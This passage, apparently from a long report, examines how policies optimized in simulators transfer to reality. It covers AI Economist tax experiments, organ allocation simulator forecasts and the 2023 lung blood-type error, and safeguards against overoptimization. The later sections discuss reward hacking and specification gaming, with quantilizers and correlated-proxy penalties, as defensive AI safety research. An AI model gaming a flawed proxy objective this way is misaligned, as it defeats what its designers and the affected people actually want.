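Training on human data creates a circular problem. The designer needs data on how people react to a good rule before training realistic virtual players, but needs those players to find a good rule. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, dealt with this by starting from a random rule and alternating between collecting human data and improving the rule. They ran this cycle seven times with 1,656 participants, at a cost of about $40,000.

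The final rule received 54.3% of the votes against a rule that gave players shares in proportion to the fraction they contributed, which was the strongest hand-written rule from the earlier study. The p-value was just under 0.06, so this could be chance. But the method used only about a quarter as many games as the earlier study and reached a similar rule without being given any good rules to start from.

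Balaguer and colleagues limited optimization. In every round except the last, they stopped training the planner after 2,000 updates, because further training would have required the virtual players to predict behaviour increasingly unlike anything in their data. They allowed 10,000 updates in the last round.

Some evidence supported this concern. Virtual players predicted games from later rounds less accurately than games from earlier ones. On data from the fourth round, the error of virtual players from the second round was about 23% higher than that of virtual players from the fourth, and the error of those from the third was about 14% higher. The researchers conclude that people's behaviour changed with the rule, which seems likely. However, the fourth-round virtual players had trained on the data used for this comparison and on more data overall, so they would have had an advantage even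 if behaviour hadn't changed.

### A tax schedule for online workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework later used in the pandemic study, applied it to income tax, and included a test with people. As in the house-building simulation described earlier, four agents trade resources (here wood and stone) and build houses, while a planner resets the taxes ten times per game. The planner sets rates for seven income brackets, and the revenue is returned to the agents in equal shares. Each agent learns to maximize its own utility, which rises with income and falls with effort.

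In the simulation, this planner scored 16% higher than the Saez tax on the product of equality and productivity. In the later journal version, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) report a 12% advantage for four agents. Both figures are for a planner that keeps adjusting its rates, but people played under a fixed schedule, which the researchers called "Camelback" because its rates rise and fall twice. In the simulation, the fixed schedule was only competitive with the Saez tax, so the test with people can't show whether the 16% advantage would have held with human participants.

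The researchers also had to change the game before people could play it:

- They removed trading, because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough.
- They made moving and gathering free of effort and raised the effort cost of building a house from 10 units to 15.
- They gave people five minutes per game, with three times as many time steps as the simulated agents had.
- They divided the income limits of all the tax brackets by three, because people earned much less than the simulated agents and would rarely have reached the upper brackets.

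The last change means the tax rates transferred but the full tax code did not. Under the original brackets, people would have paid rates meant for much poorer agents. The researchers could correct this because they had seen how much people earned in the game.

The participants were US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who earned about $20 an hour. Some blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated agents didn't learn to do. The researchers think this was partly because people couldn't trade and partly because many people expect to benefit from keeping others away from resources.

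Zheng and colleagues write that their framework doesn't suffer from the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to each new tax. The test with people suggests that this adaptation answers only part of the critique. The agents adapt by maximizing a utility function that the researchers wrote, and people may react differently.

Even so, the schedule did reasonably well. In a first batch of 51 usable games, it scored about the same on equality times productivity as the Saez tax and the US federal rates, and significantly better than no tax. In a second batch of 60 games, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer players.

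The second result is weak evidence for several reasons. The 60 games were split among four taxes, so each tax had only about 15. The planner had trained on equality times productivity, but its clear win was on a different measure. The researchers also excluded 14 of the 125 games because total production was below 1,000 coins. Many of those games had connection problems or inactive players, but a tax that discourages work also lowers production, so this rule could have removed some of a bad tax's worst results.

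The Saez tax may also have been a weak baseline. Saez's formula requires an estimate of how strongly income responds to tax, which the 2020 study got from a regression on the simulated agents. In the 2022 version, a regression of this kind estimates this response at about 0.87, but a value of around 3, which means lower taxes, leads to the best results. The participants may therefore have played under a version of the Saez tax that wasn't the best one even for simulated agents.

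The choice of schedule could also have introduced some optimizer's curse. The researchers picked it from a set of trained schedules and report that schedules from planners with more random behaviour transferred less well, which suggests that they tried more than one on people before the main test. The experiment shows that a schedule designed for simulated workers can perform respectably with people in a similar game, but it gives little support for the claim that such a schedule is better than the best conventional alternative.

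### Conditions that favored transfer

None of these optimized rules failed badly with people, whereas optimization did fail badly in many of the experiments with deliberately flawed proxies. However, the tests with people were easier than real norm design in several ways.

The most successful simulators were trained on data from people who played the same game and were recruited in much the same way as the people in the final test. The researchers also collected data under many different rules, so the training data included people's reactions to generosity, strictness and random treatment. A government can't collect such data by randomly assigning citizens to unusual tax codes. The rational-player comparison shows what can happen without such data, even in a game with four players and ten rounds.

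Players in these games could do very little except choose a number. In the pool game, they couldn't talk, form alliances or leave for another group. Every transaction was visible to the planner, so they couldn't evade it. The tax game gave people more freedom, some of which they used to block each other, but they still had far fewer options than real taxpayers do.

The stakes were also low. A coin in the pool game was worth 0.8 pence, so each player in a group that kept the pool full would earn around 11 pence per round. A person who accepts temporary exclusion from a game with such small payoffs may react very differently to losing a month's income. Koster and colleagues recruited only in the UK and the US and collected no demographic data, so they can't tell whether the planner works better for some groups than others.

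Simulations with virtual players predicted that the first planner could keep the pool going for 271 rounds on average, but people played at most 40 rounds per game in that experiment, so its performance with people over longer games is also untested. Koster and colleagues also simulated pools of different sizes and growth rates. The planner still did well when pools were larger or grew faster, but this result depends on the virtual players behaving realistically in conditions that no participant had faced.

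Tacchetti and colleagues warn that models trained by imitation can perform poorly outside their data and can miss sudden shifts in a whole group's behaviour. They give the example of telephones, which spread quickly once enough people had one. Tax evasion could spread similarly if people stop paying once they see that many others don't. A half-hour game among four strangers is unlikely to reveal such a shift.

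The researchers also point out that a trained participant might be able to disrupt these rules, and that people who know their behaviour will be used to train a planner could act strategically to influence it. A company with a large tax bill would have the money and the motive to do this. The participants in these experiments had neither, and the researchers didn't recruit or train anyone to exploit the planner.

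All of these experiments come from two research groups, one at DeepMind and one at Salesforce. The 2025 review describes their results but doesn't mention an independent replication of any of them. In the original AI Economist study, tax rates exceeded 50% at every income level and were highest for people with low incomes. The online workers who took part had no chance to reject these taxes, and the review expresses doubt that voters would accept them.

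## Field records: rules chosen with simulations and what followed

US rules for allocating donated organs determine who gets a transplant and who keeps waiting, and some patients die waiting. Officials have used simulators to compare proposed rules since 1995, as Sandıkçı, Tunç and Tanrıöver (2019) recount in *A New Simulation Model for Kidney Transplantation in the United States*. A national registry collects data on every donor, candidate and transplant, so researchers can check a simulator's predictions against what happened after a rule took effect.

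The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes these rules. When an organ becomes available, the rule ranks the candidates, and the network offers them the organ in that order until a hospital accepts it for its patient. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) maintains the simulators.

### How a simulated allocation model works

The registry's lung simulator replays a real period with a different rule. In the version that Lehr, Skeans and Valapour (2020) tested in *Validating thoracic simulated allocation model predictions for impact of broader geographic sharing*, the candidates and donors come from July 2009 to June 2011. The program goes through the donors one at a time:

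- It ranks the candidates by the rule under test.
- It offers the lungs to the first candidate. A statistical model of past decisions determines whether the hospital accepts. If the hospital declines, the offer goes to the next candidate.
- An accepted offer counts as a transplant, and another model predicts when the recipient will die.
- A candidate who never accepts an offer stays on the list and may die there.

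Someone who received a transplant in 2010 may not get one in the simulation. The records can't show how that person's illness would have developed without the transplant, so the program has to estimate it. The program then counts transplants and deaths, overall and for groups of patients. The registry normally repeats this ten times with the donors in a different order and averages the results.

This simulator has a much firmer basis than the tax society did because most of its inputs are real records. The acceptance model represents how hospitals react, and it assumes they will keep deciding as they did under the old rule.

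The older simulators were too slow for an intensive search. Sandıkçı and colleagues found that the public version of the kidney simulator took about two hours to run a one-year simulation. At that speed, the 25 million runs of a full-length search over tax codes would take more than 5,000 years on one computer. Officials spent about a decade developing the 2014 kidney rules and simulated well over 30 options in that time, according to Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*.

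### Lungs in 2017

Until November 2017, lungs went first to candidates in the donor's service area, a district with historical borders. After a court order, the network replaced the district with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. Lehr and colleagues compared the simulator's predictions with what happened in the year before and the year after the change. The rates below are per 100 waitlist-years, where one waitlist-year is one candidate waiting for a year.

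| Outcome | Predicted, old rule | Predicted, new rule | Observed, year before | Observed, year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 137.5 | 137.0 | 206.9 | 202.5 |
| Deaths while waiting | 13.6 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 16.7 |

Real transplant rates were about 50% higher than the simulated ones, but the simulator correctly predicted that the new rule would make no meaningful difference overall. This success is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who assumed that new rules never change anything would have made the same prediction.

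The predictions for particular groups were less accurate. The simulator predicted slightly more transplants for patients with pulmonary fibrosis and slightly fewer for those with chronic obstructive lung disease, but neither change happened. For patients with the highest urgency scores, 60 and above, it predicted a 15% rise in transplants. The observed rise was 11%, which could be due to chance. That prediction may have been roughly right, but there were too few patients to confirm it. The simulator predicted no change in the transplant rate at hospitals that did fewer than ten lung transplants a year. The rate there fell, but those hospitals had only 2% of the candidates.

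*Simulation of DSA-Free Lung Allocation* (Skeans, Pyke and colleagues, 2019) tested both the 250-mile circle that was enacted and a 500-mile circle, which led to more transplants and fewer deaths in the simulator. Since the enacted rule didn't have the best score, its selection is no reason to expect that score to be inflated.

### Kidneys and livers

In December 2014 the network substantially revised its kidney rules, partly because of simulation results. *Projection versus Reality* (Gustafson, Israni and colleagues, 2016) compared the predicted changes with the real ones over the first nine months.

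| Outcome | Predicted increase (%) | Actual increase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants to Black candidates | 1 | Nearly 6 |
| Transplants to Hispanic candidates | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Transplants to candidates incompatible with about 99% of donors | 0.3 | 2 |
| Transplants to candidates incompatible with almost all donors | 2 | 9 |
| Transplants to candidates with blood type B | 5 | 0.5 |
| Transplants to candidates aged 18 to 34 | 5 | 4 |
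| Sharing of kidneys between areas | 2 | Nearly 10 |

The simulator correctly predicted the direction of every change in the table, but several of the predicted sizes were off by a factor of four or more. In five of the seven rows, the real change was larger than the predicted one. If the main problem had been an inflated score for the winning rule, we would expect the benefits to fall short of the predictions. This clearly happened only for blood type B, where the simulator predicted a large gain and almost none occurred.

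The liver simulator did better on a rule called Share35, which took effect in June 2013. It gave the sickest patients, those with an urgency score of 35 or more, access to livers from their whole region. Pyke, Schladt and colleagues (2015) give these figures in *Historical Comparison of Projected and Observed Liver Transplants*:

| Outcome | Simulated, before and after | Observed, before and after |
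|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 patient-years, sickest patients | 862, 1,258 | 1,085, 1,478 |
| Deaths per 100 waitlist-years, sickest patients | 105, 100 | 157, 143 |
| Livers shared within the region | 28.6%, 33.5% | 20.4%, 31.8% |
| Recovered livers that nobody used | 9.3%, 8.9% | 10.1%, 9.5% |

The transplant rate rose by 396 in the simulation and by 393 in reality, even though the simulator started from a level about a fifth too low. The simulator underestimated the growth in regional sharing by more than half. However, Pyke and colleagues used a 2014 version of the simulator, so they were reconstructing a change that had already happened.

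The next large liver reform was disputed before it began. In December 2018, officials voted to replace districts with circles around donor hospitals, a system called acuity circles. The simulator predicted that 26 districts would each lose at least 10% of their transplants, 807 livers in all, but that only 10 more patients would die waiting in those districts. Lynch, Ross and Karp (2019) challenged this prediction in *Paradoxical Liver Simulated Allocation Model (LSAM) Projections for Changes to Waitlist Mortality*. In their data, areas that stood to lose livers already had a higher risk of death at 31 of 35 levels of the urgency score.

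A low number of extra deaths is possible, because the livers would go to more urgent patients elsewhere, and a less urgent patient may survive a longer wait. Lynch and colleagues give a good reason to doubt the forecast, but their data predate the reform and can't show whether the forecast was wrong.

### Why the sizes were wrong

Researchers suspect that old data and changes in behavior caused the prediction errors. The lung simulator used records of patients from 2009 to 2011 to predict what would happen in 2018. By then, the number of lung donors had grown by 41%, and 31% of candidates were 65 or older, compared with 18% in the simulator. Old records distort the predicted outcome under each rule more than the predicted difference between the old and new rules, because the simulator applies both rules to the same patients. They can still distort that difference if the new rule favors a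 group that has since grown or shrunk.

Gustafson and colleagues also blame the simulator's inability to predict how hospitals will change which patients they list and which organs they accept. The Lucas critique applies here too. Suppose an old rule offers a kidney to distant hospitals only after all the nearby ones have refused it. Many of those kidneys will be poor, so the records will show distant hospitals declining most offers. If a new rule sends good kidneys to distant hospitals first, they may accept far more. An acceptance model that doesn't fully account for quality would then predict too little sharing, which is the error the kidney simulator made.

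These comparisons can't show how much each cause contributed. They also set one period against another, so a rise in donations between the two would look like an effect of the rule.

SRTR has since built a new simulator and now assesses its components against each question a committee wants answered. Weaver, Wood and Pyke (2024) describe one such assessment in *KIPA2024_01 Simulation Analysis Report*. They assembled nine versions of the simulator for kidneys and pancreases, with different models of acceptance and of which organs go unused, and compared the output with records from 2020 to 2023.

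For kidneys, the best version slightly overestimated how many organs hospitals used but reproduced most of the differences between groups. For pancreases, all versions reproduced the records poorly on most questions. Weaver and colleagues concluded that the pancreas committee should evaluate proposed rules with methods other than simulation.

### How the 2023 lung score got its weights

In March 2023 the network replaced its lung rules with a score. The old rules sorted candidates into ordered groups, such as those with the donor's exact blood type within 250 miles. The new system adds up points and ranks everyone on one list:

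| Attribute | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant (less gives more points) | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Ease of transport from the donor's hospital | 10 |
| Blood type | 5 |
| Height | 5 |
| Immune sensitivity to donors | 5 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 |

Like the tax codes, this is a norm system, but it sets weights instead of rates. The weights came from opinion, optimization and simulation. In 2020, the network's lung committee and members of the public ranked the attributes in an exercise whose results could inform the weights, according to OPTN (2020). UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the network, explains that analysts also used thousands of past rankings to estimate the weights implied by the existing rules. The three sets of weights differed, so the committee planned to focus on the differences.

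Papalexopoulos and colleagues, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and UNOS, then carried out a real search. They drew 10,000 sets of weights at random and ran each one 20 times in the 2015 version of the lung simulator, 200,000 runs in total. They then fitted simple formulas that predict the simulator's results from the weights. An optimizer could use these formulas to find good weights within seconds, such as those with the fewest deaths among policies that didn't increase the differences in transplant rates between blood types.

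The formulas imitated the simulator closely, explaining 98% of the variance in simulated deaths, so any error in the simulator would carry over into them. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend telling policymakers about the simulator's limitations.

The committee used the results to choose several weights. It gave transport 10 points because lower weights made lungs travel farther while few additional patients survived the wait, and deaths rose quickly at higher weights. It gave children 20 points because the search suggested that 15 to 20 would keep their transplant rates high.

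Blood type received a weight of only 5. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) reports that raising this weight increased transplants for type O patients and reduced them for everyone else. The committee used that analysis to help justify a low weight.

The registry then ran its own simulations, which Wey, Miller and colleagues (2021) reported in *Continuous distribution simulations for lung transplant*. Valapour describes a comparison of six sets of weights that used newer patients, from 2018 and 2019. The sets gave transport a weight of 10, 15 or 20, and counted urgency either the same as survival after a transplant or twice as much. The network adopted a version with 10 points for transport and equal weights for urgency and survival.

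The MIT team predicted that the new system would reduce deaths on the waiting list by about 20%, and the registry predicted about 40%. The registry's simulations also showed higher transplant rates for type O patients in every version. MIT Sloan announced that the system was projected to be fairer across blood groups.

### What happened to patients with blood type O

Type O patients can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors. Type O lungs are compatible with every blood type, so if the rule doesn't reserve enough of them for type O patients, they will go to patients with other blood types.

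In *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, Swanner (2023) reports the official figures for the three months before and after the change. Transplants to type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while transplants to patients of every other blood type rose. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients dropped from 86.3% to 67.5%. Type O patients made up about half of the candidates in both periods, but their share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%.

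While investigating the gap, the registry found that its simulator had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. In the simulator, type O patients had twice as many donors as in reality, so part of the predicted increase was a simulator artifact, consisting of transplants that no hospital would perform. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, explains in *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type* that the real matching system did screen out incompatible donors.

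The committee had considered giving type O patients more priority. It decided against this because the simulations suggested that these patients would already do better, so extra priority might have been unfair to everyone else.

Type O patients got even less priority than a weight of 5 suggests. The points for blood type came from the formula

$$\text{points}=5\cdot\frac{100^{x}-1}{99}$$

where $x$ is the share of donors with an incompatible blood type. For type O, $x$ is 0.50, which gives 0.455 points. A type A patient got 0.046. If the two were otherwise equal, the type A patient needed an advantage of only 0.41 points in urgency, on a scale of 25, to come first for a type O lung.

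The Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) reports that the network put the shortfall at roughly 35 transplants in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team estimated 138. Estimates of the harm depend heavily on the baseline. Type O patients received 32 fewer transplants than in the previous three months. But total transplants had risen, and if type O patients had kept their earlier share, they would have received about 81 more than they did.

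The reform did much better on its main goal. Over six months, the rate at which candidates died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 23 to 17 per 100 patient-years, according to OPTN (2023). This 26% drop was between the two predictions. The rule may not account for all of it, because total transplants also rose by 11%, and OPTN (2024) cautions that changes in behaviour or clinical practice may affect the system.

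### Correcting the score

The committee had planned to monitor transplants by blood type, and it saw the decline in the first report, in July 2023. The network approved a correction on September 22 and put it into effect five days later.

The committee's leaders reviewed 11 ways of awarding the points. The MIT team tested them in a version of the 2015 simulator without the blood-type error. The registry also took real rankings from March to July 2023, reordered them under each proposal and assumed that the patient now in the original recipient's position would accept the lungs. This method needs no acceptance model, but it can't account for changes in hospitals' decisions. Both methods indicated that the committee's chosen proposal would help type O patients.

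The chosen scale gives type O patients the full 5 points:

| Blood type | Original points | Corrected points |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.4550 | 5.0000 |
| B | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

A type A patient now needs an advantage of about 4.7 points elsewhere to come before an otherwise equal type O patient.

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) found that the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% after the correction, adjusting for differences between patients. It was still about half the rate that type A patients had before the correction. A later review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, also finds that type O patients remain at a disadvantage.

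Lyden and colleagues estimate that if the corrected score had applied from the start, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants (95% confidence interval 35 to 81). About five fewer type O patients would have died waiting, but about five more patients with other blood types would have, so total deaths on the waiting list would have stayed at about 105. The researchers work for or with the registry that made the original error, though their estimate of the additional transplants is well above the network's figure of 35.

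If the estimate is right, a designer who compared the two scores only by total deaths would have found no difference between them. The original error changed who got the lungs, which only a separate count for each blood type revealed.

### Forecast error and overoptimization

None of these reforms provides real outcomes under both a lightly and a heavily optimized rule, which we would need to tell overoptimization from a forecast error.

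Most of the reforms also involved very little optimization. Choosing the best of six equally good rules would inflate the winner's score by only about 1.3 standard errors. These records are therefore better evidence of how wrong simulators are than of how much an intensive search would exploit their errors.

A search doesn't seem to have selected the registry's blood-type error. The error was present for every set of weights in the final comparison, so choosing among them couldn't have favored it. The error did harm by making extra priority for type O patients seem unnecessary.

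The MIT search is harder to judge. If its simulator had the same error, the limit on differences between blood types would have been too easy to meet. The optimizer could then have exploited the error by moving points from blood type to urgency with no apparent penalty. Swanner attributes the error to the 2021 version of the simulator, but the search used the 2015 version. The MIT team later adjusted the 2015 version to deal with the problem, but that doesn't settle whether the error was present in the original search.

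The predicted travel distance was also far too low. With 10 points for transport, Papalexopoulos and colleagues predicted that the median lung would travel about 175 nautical miles, close to the 167 they used for the old rules. The actual median rose from 193 miles to 359. The researchers had warned that predictions become less reliable as a policy moves away from current distances, but they considered the 10-point weight safe from this problem. They could not tell from the predicted distance, which came from the same simulator, that the policy would move so far from the data.

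The registry's simulations did predict longer distances, and the enacted weights were not exactly those the optimizer produced. So the error on distance doesn't prove overoptimization either, though an error of this kind could mislead a search for weights that reduce deaths while keeping distance under a limit. RT Magazine reports that a recent amendment gives transport more weight, and that policies emphasizing distance tend to push type O patients further down the list.

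The kidney figures are another reason to be careful with harder searches. The simulator underestimated the gain for some groups and overestimated it tenfold for blood type B. If its errors vary as much between rules as they do between groups, a search for the rule that most helps a particular group could easily pick one whose predicted benefit is mostly simulator error. The 2014 comparison covers only one new rule, so it can't show whether the errors vary that much between rules. This may soon matter, because Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues are working toward a points system for kidneys (*Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, 2025).

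## Safeguards against overoptimization and how well they are tested

A designer can reduce sampling noise with more computation. Reducing the reality gap and proxy error requires other measures, such as different simulators, limits on the search, and data from people who live under the norm. Most of these measures come from robotics, AI safety and long-term planning. Researchers have tested them mainly on robots and in simulations, so how well they would work on a tax code is partly a matter of judgment.

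### Fresh runs for the finalists

The safeguard that needs the least computation is to save the best candidates from a search, say 20 tax codes, and score each one again with random numbers that the search never used. Suppose, as before, that the grade of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.2. With 50,000 fresh runs per code, the standard error is about 0.0009. If all 20 codes are equally good and the designer picks the one with the highest new score, that score will be too high by about 0.002 on average. Scoring the winner once more on another batch of fresh runs removes this bias. Re-scoring the 20 codes takes a million runs, about 4% of a full-length search.

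This corrects the reported score only for luck. A code of norms that scores 0.95 because the simulated agents can't hide their money will score 0.95 again when it is retested.

Muratore and colleagues extended the idea from random runs to random simulators. They trained a robot controller on a sample of simulators that differ in settings such as mass and friction. The best average score over the sample is biased upward, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse, and they proved that this bias tends to shrink as the sample grows. Their algorithm re-scores a candidate on sampled simulators, estimates how far it falls short of the best score achievable there, and stops training once the estimated shortfall is small enough. Controllers trained this way worked on two real balancing devices without further training.

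The method assumes that the real device resembles a random draw from the same range of simulators. An engineer can give a plausible range for friction, but nobody has such a range for all the ways people might respond to a new tax.

### Searching over several simulators

Designers commonly fit a simulator's parameters to past data and then optimize as if the fitted values were correct. The resulting policy can be too specialized to those values, as *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) explains. The usual remedy is to vary the parameters during the search and choose the policy with the best average or worst-case performance. This reduces the part of the reality gap caused by wrong parameter values.

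The single-tax example from the theory section shows what this can and can't do. Let the tax base be

$$0.837\left(\frac{1-t}{0.7}\right)^{k}$$

where $t$ is the tax rate and $k$ measures how strongly people respond to it. Every value of $k$ fits the data at the current rate of 0.3. The naive simulator had $k=0$ and recommended a rate of 100%, which raised nothing, because the real value was 0.5.

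Suppose the designer uses two simulators, with $k=0$ and $k=0.5$, and picks the tax rate with the highest worst-case revenue. The search returns a rate of 0.67, which is the true optimum, with revenue of 0.385. But if people really didn't respond to the tax, the designer would collect 0.558 instead of the 0.837 available.

Suppose the real value is $k=2$. At a rate of 0.67, revenue is only 0.126, half of what the current rate brings in. Both simulators understate how strongly people respond, so neither an average nor a worst case over the two can reveal the problem.

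Averaging simulators cannot remove errors that they all share. Suppose the shared error varies between norm systems with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each simulator adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. One simulator's total error then has a standard deviation of 0.14. Averaging four simulators lowers it to 0.11, and averaging a hundred only lowers it to 0.10. Shared errors are likely, because people who build simulators use the same data and theories, and increasingly the same language models.

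A designer can also keep one simulator out of the search and use it only for a final test. In the tax example, a held-out simulator with $k=2$ would have predicted the drop in revenue, but the new rate would have passed a test with $k=0.25$. The test's value therefore depends on how the held-out simulator's assumptions differ from those of the others. The test also works only once, because a designer who keeps adjusting the search until the result passes has made the held-out simulator part of the search.

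### Too much noise can mislead a search too

Adding random noise to a simulator can also stop a search from relying on its fine details. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested this in the 1990s with a small two-wheeled robot. They evolved neural networks in simulation to avoid obstacles or to find a lamp, then loaded them onto the real robot. The simulator's sensors and motors had either no noise, as much noise as they had measured on the robot, or twice as much. They judged by eye how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated one. Each entry in the table is the average mark out of 10 for five networks.

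| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

In a simulator without noise, one network learned to circle the room by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off course and hit objects on its blind side. With double noise, one light-seeking network came to depend on the noise, because only random jolts could push both of its light sensors above the level needed to drive forward. As a result, the real robot mostly jittered from side to side.

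The samples are small and the scores are subjective, and Jakobi and colleagues say their evidence that noise can hide a simulator's flaws is inconclusive. The double-noise failure is still a useful warning for norm design. If a designer makes the number of tax evaders vary wildly between runs, the search may find a code that does well only because of that variation.

### Learning where the simulator is wrong

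A designer can try to find out where the simulator is accurate and keep the search there, instead of improving the simulator everywhere. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) applies this approach to a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers. The best gaits found in simulation covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds in the simulator, but only 411 on the real robot.

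To see why, they tried 5,500 settings on the real robot and the same number in simulation. The simulator showed four regions of fast gaits, while the real robot had only one important region, which partly overlapped with one of the four. Many gaits were good in both, so the simulator was accurate enough to be useful, but nothing restricted the search to the areas where the simulator was accurate.

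Their method has two objectives, the simulated distance and a prediction of how closely the real gait will match the simulated one. The prediction comes from about ten tests on the real robot. Every 20 generations, the program sends the robot the candidate that differs most from the rest and updates the prediction with the result.

The gaits found this way covered about the same distance in reality as in simulation, and beat those from every alternative Mouret and colleagues tried, including searching directly on the real robot. The method gives up some performance for predictability, so these were not the best possible gaits.

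This is probably the best-tested remedy for a reality gap, but it is hard to apply to norm design. Ten trials of a walking robot take minutes, while ten trials of a tax code would need ten willing towns and perhaps several years. A tax code with twelve parameters would also need more trials than a gait with two. Towns are also least likely to accept the candidate that differs most from the rest.

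When the real outcomes of several norms are already known, a designer can at least check whether the simulator ranks those norms correctly. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes such a check for robots, based on the correlation between performance in simulation and performance in reality. A correlation near 0 indicates that the learning program exploited the simulator.

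Dann and colleagues propose building this kind of check into the simulator's training. They treat training as a game in which one player adjusts the simulator and an adversary looks for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value. This would be an ideal test for a norm simulator, but the adversary needs evidence about real values, which is missing for norms that nobody has tried.

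### Looking for the conditions in which a norm fails

Planners face deep uncertainty when they can't agree on a model or on how likely different futures are. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes a method that uses computation to choose better strategies in this situation without making better predictions. Analysts run each proposed strategy through a very large number of plausible futures. They then use statistical programs to find the conditions in which it does badly, so they can revise the strategy or compare it with others. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents this as a cycle that repeats until decision-makers settle on a strategy.

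*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* describes a variant that starts with an optimization search and then stress-tests the strategies it finds. This variant is the closest to norm design. Trott and colleagues did a small part of it when they rescaled two effects in their pandemic simulator. A full analysis would also vary assumptions such as the arrival date of a vaccine, on which their optimized policies seemed to rely.

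The analysis describes when a norm fails, for example "this code lowers equality if more than a fifth of people evade". Officials can watch for that condition after they adopt the norm. But the analysis uses simulated futures, so it can't find a failure that none of the simulators can produce. It is also hard to test whether the method leads to better decisions, because officials can observe how a strategy performs in only one of the thousands of futures it was designed for.

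These analyses need many runs, which is a problem for slow agent-based models. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) reduces the number needed by fitting a fast statistical approximation to a limited set of runs. It then tests whether changing a parameter changes which policy is best, which is more useful than testing whether the outcome changes. If a parameter alters every policy's score by the same amount, the designer can tolerate a poor estimate of it. The number of evaders in Montes and Sierra's tax society needs a more accurate estimate, because it affects which tax code scores best.

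### Drawing from a trusted set

An error could still go undetected in every simulator. A designer can limit the damage by restricting how far the search can move from norms with a known track record.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes one such method, the quantilizer. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed it. The designer begins with a trusted distribution of options, such as tax codes that comparable countries have enacted. The program ranks them by score and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$, rather than deliberately choosing the highest scorer.

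This limits the expected harm, whatever is wrong with the score. Let $D(N)$ be the probability of norm system $N$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(N)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Since the quantilizer keeps only a fraction $q$ of the distribution, $Q(N)$ is at most $D(N)/q$. For any cost $c(N)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_N Q(N)\,c(N)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_N D(N)\,c(N)$$

With $q=0.1$, the expected cost is therefore at most ten times that of picking a code at random from the trusted distribution.

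For example, suppose the distribution contains 1,000 equally likely codes. One of them would cause 100 units of harm and the others none, so a random pick has an expected harm of 0.1. In the worst case, the simulator ranks the harmful code first. A search for the highest score then always picks it, causing 100 units of harm. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ picks at random from the top 100 codes, so it picks the harmful one 1% of the time and its expected harm is 1.

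The bound applies equally to sampling noise, the reality gap and proxy error, but the designer has to accept a lower score to get it. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.24 for the best of 1,000. Only part of the lost score would have been error, and the rest would have been real improvement.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on a toy car, a simulated hopping robot and a pinball game. Each task had a flawed objective, and recordings of human play served as the trusted distribution. The quantilizers beat programs that fully optimized the flawed objective in all three tasks. Compared with a program that imitated all the human play, a quantilizer did substantially better only in the hopping task, with $q=0.01$, and the quantilizers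 did somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The programs only approximated a true quantilizer, which may partly explain these results.

Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on which way the score errs. It holds when there is a limit on how far the score can understate an option's true value. If the score can understate options by a lot, plain imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee.

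Repeated use weakens the bound. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a government draws a new code every year with $q=0.1$, a harmful sequence of three codes can be up to $10^3$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, which is a serious problem for norms. The random codes that start a genetic algorithm have no track record. Enacted codes do, but there are few of them, and a code that worked in one country may have depended on that country's courts or tax office. Legislators are also unlikely to pick a law at random. If they choose their favourite from the top tenth instead, the bound no longer applies, because their favourite could be the disastrous one.

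### A penalty for unfamiliar outcomes

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as current practice. A measure is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. By this definition, a policy that improves on the base policy isn't reward hacking, even if further optimization has made it worse than an earlier version.

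Their remedy is to maximize

$$\text{proxy reward}-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mu}{\mu_0}-1\right]$$

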